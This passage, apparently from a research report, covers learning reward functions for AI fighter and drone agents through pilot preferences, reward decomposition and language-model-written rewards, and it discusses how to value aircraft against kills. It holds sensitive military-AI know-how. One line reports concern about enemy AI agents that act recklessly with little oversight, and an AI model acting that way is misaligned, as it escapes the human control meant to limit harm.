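Formulas, rather than pilots, made the judgements in these experiments. In the chasing task, for example, the formula rewarded staying 20 units from the other jet and deducted 100 for every step below a safe height. Using formulas let Bewley and colleagues compare the learned reward with a known correct one, and they also tried simulated judges that made mistakes. The results are good evidence that the method can recover a reward, but they don't show what fighter pilots would prefer. The researchers spent several hours writing formulas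 that produced reasonable behaviour, which they consider an argument for learning rewards from people instead.

More recently, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained acrobatic drone policies in simulation and flew them on a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training. The drone performed continuous loops and a vertical figure of eight. Their hand-made rewards matched human judgement only 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with about half for random guesses between two flights.

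Their method trains several reward models and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. It has people judge some of the pairs on which the models disagree, and gives the agent a bonus for exploring situations where the models disagree. The resulting agent performed 88.4 per cent as well as one trained directly on the hand-made reward, compared with 55.2 per cent for an older preference method.

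Merk and colleagues obtained the 88.4 per cent using simulated judges, so it does not measure agreement with people. These judges chose according to the hand-made reward, which often conflicted with people's choices. For a dogfighting agent, pilots would have to judge the finished policy's fights as well as supply the training choices.

### Explaining a reward, or having a language model write one

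Pilots can judge an agent better if they know why it acted. Reward decomposition keeps the parts of a reward separate during training, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. If a reward R is the sum of several terms, the agent's estimate of future reward, Q, splits in the same way:

R = R₁ + R₂ + … and Q = Q₁ + Q₂ + …

Engineers can then compare two actions term by term. Lockheed's rewards were already sums, so this method could help explain why its agent broke off head-on attacks at about 800 feet. If the value of continuing the attack fell mainly because of the term for hits taken, the shape of the reward would be a likely cause.

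*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (2025) lists reward decomposition among methods researchers have used in close air combat. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines reward decomposition with records of the aircraft's paths and maps of which inputs influenced the agent most. In both settings, the aim is to show people which goals drove a decision.

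*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) instead compares the reward a simulated fighter earned for its chosen action with the reward it would have earned for each alternative, averaged over 1,000 test episodes. When the agent chose to shoot, shooting earned more than the alternatives. This is a useful check that the agent had learned to maximise its reward, but an agent trained on a bad reward could pass it just as easily. An explanation built from the reward also leaves out any danger that the reward omits.

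A pilot could also describe the desired behaviour in words and have a language model turn the description into a reward formula. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) tested a reward written by a language model for drones that had to save energy. The best agent used up to 6.8 per cent less energy than the same type of agent with a reward written by hand.

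No published study seems to have tested machine-written rewards in air combat, where the task would be harder in at least one respect. The researchers could tell which reward was better because energy use is easy to measure. In air combat, a language model could easily write a penalty for head-on gun attacks, but somebody would still have to decide how large it should be compared with the reward for a kill.

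### Would pilots teach the agent peacetime habits?

A reward learned from fighter pilots might teach an agent their peacetime habit of avoiding head-on gun attacks. It might also teach the standard manoeuvres for getting behind an enemy, which *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes. These habits could matter in a war against agents trained without them. In *‘It’s not science fiction’*, Barrett (2026) reports that experts are concerned about fast and reckless enemy AI agents that may have less oversight than American ones.

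This is a serious problem for inverse reinforcement learning because almost all the available recordings would come from practice fights. Researchers could ask pilots to fly under wartime rules in a simulator, but the pilots would have little experience of the head-on shot and might fly it badly.

Preference learning is more flexible, because researchers can tell the judges which rules apply. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, people similarly compare two drives and choose the more ethically appropriate one rather than the one they would enjoy more. The next table uses hypothetical numbers to show pilots comparing the same rear and head-on attacks under two sets of instructions.

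| What the judges are told | Prefer the rear attack | Reward for rear minus reward for head-on |
|---|---|---|
| Practice fight, training rules apply | 80 of 100 | 1.39 |
| War, expendable aircraft, single enemy | 30 of 100 | −0.85 |
| Both sets of answers combined | 110 of 200 | 0.20 |

The combined reward gives the two attacks nearly equal scores, which is wrong for both situations. Researchers should therefore record the instructions with each choice and give them to the reward model as an input.

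Pilots told to ignore a rule may still follow it. Researchers could check by showing the same pilots the same fights under both sets of instructions. If the pilots' choices barely change, the reason may be habit or a reasonable fear of collision. Small effects would also be hard to detect. Finding a fall from 80 to 70 per cent would take roughly 300 independent judgements under each set of instructions, and repeated answers from the same few pilots are not independent.

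Debriefings after practice missions would be a convenient place to collect some of these judgements. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes an AI assistant that the laboratory is adding to debriefings for the Air Force's experimental drone-wingman unit. A similar tool could show pilots two versions of a fight and record which they preferred and under what rules.

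Habit would probably matter less if researchers asked about outcomes rather than manoeuvres. Simulations and flight tests can measure how well an agent aims in a head-on pass, which pilots have no special knowledge of. Pilots and commanders know more about what an aircraft is worth. Researchers could ask whether they would accept an 80 per cent chance of a kill with a 20 per cent chance of losing the wingman, or would rather let the enemy go. Someone who accepts those odds but refuses a 70 per cent chance of a kill with a 30 per cent chance of loss values the aircraft at between 2.3 and 4 kills. For an uncrewed wingman, the commander should probably have the final say on that value, because the commander knows what else the aircraft has to do.
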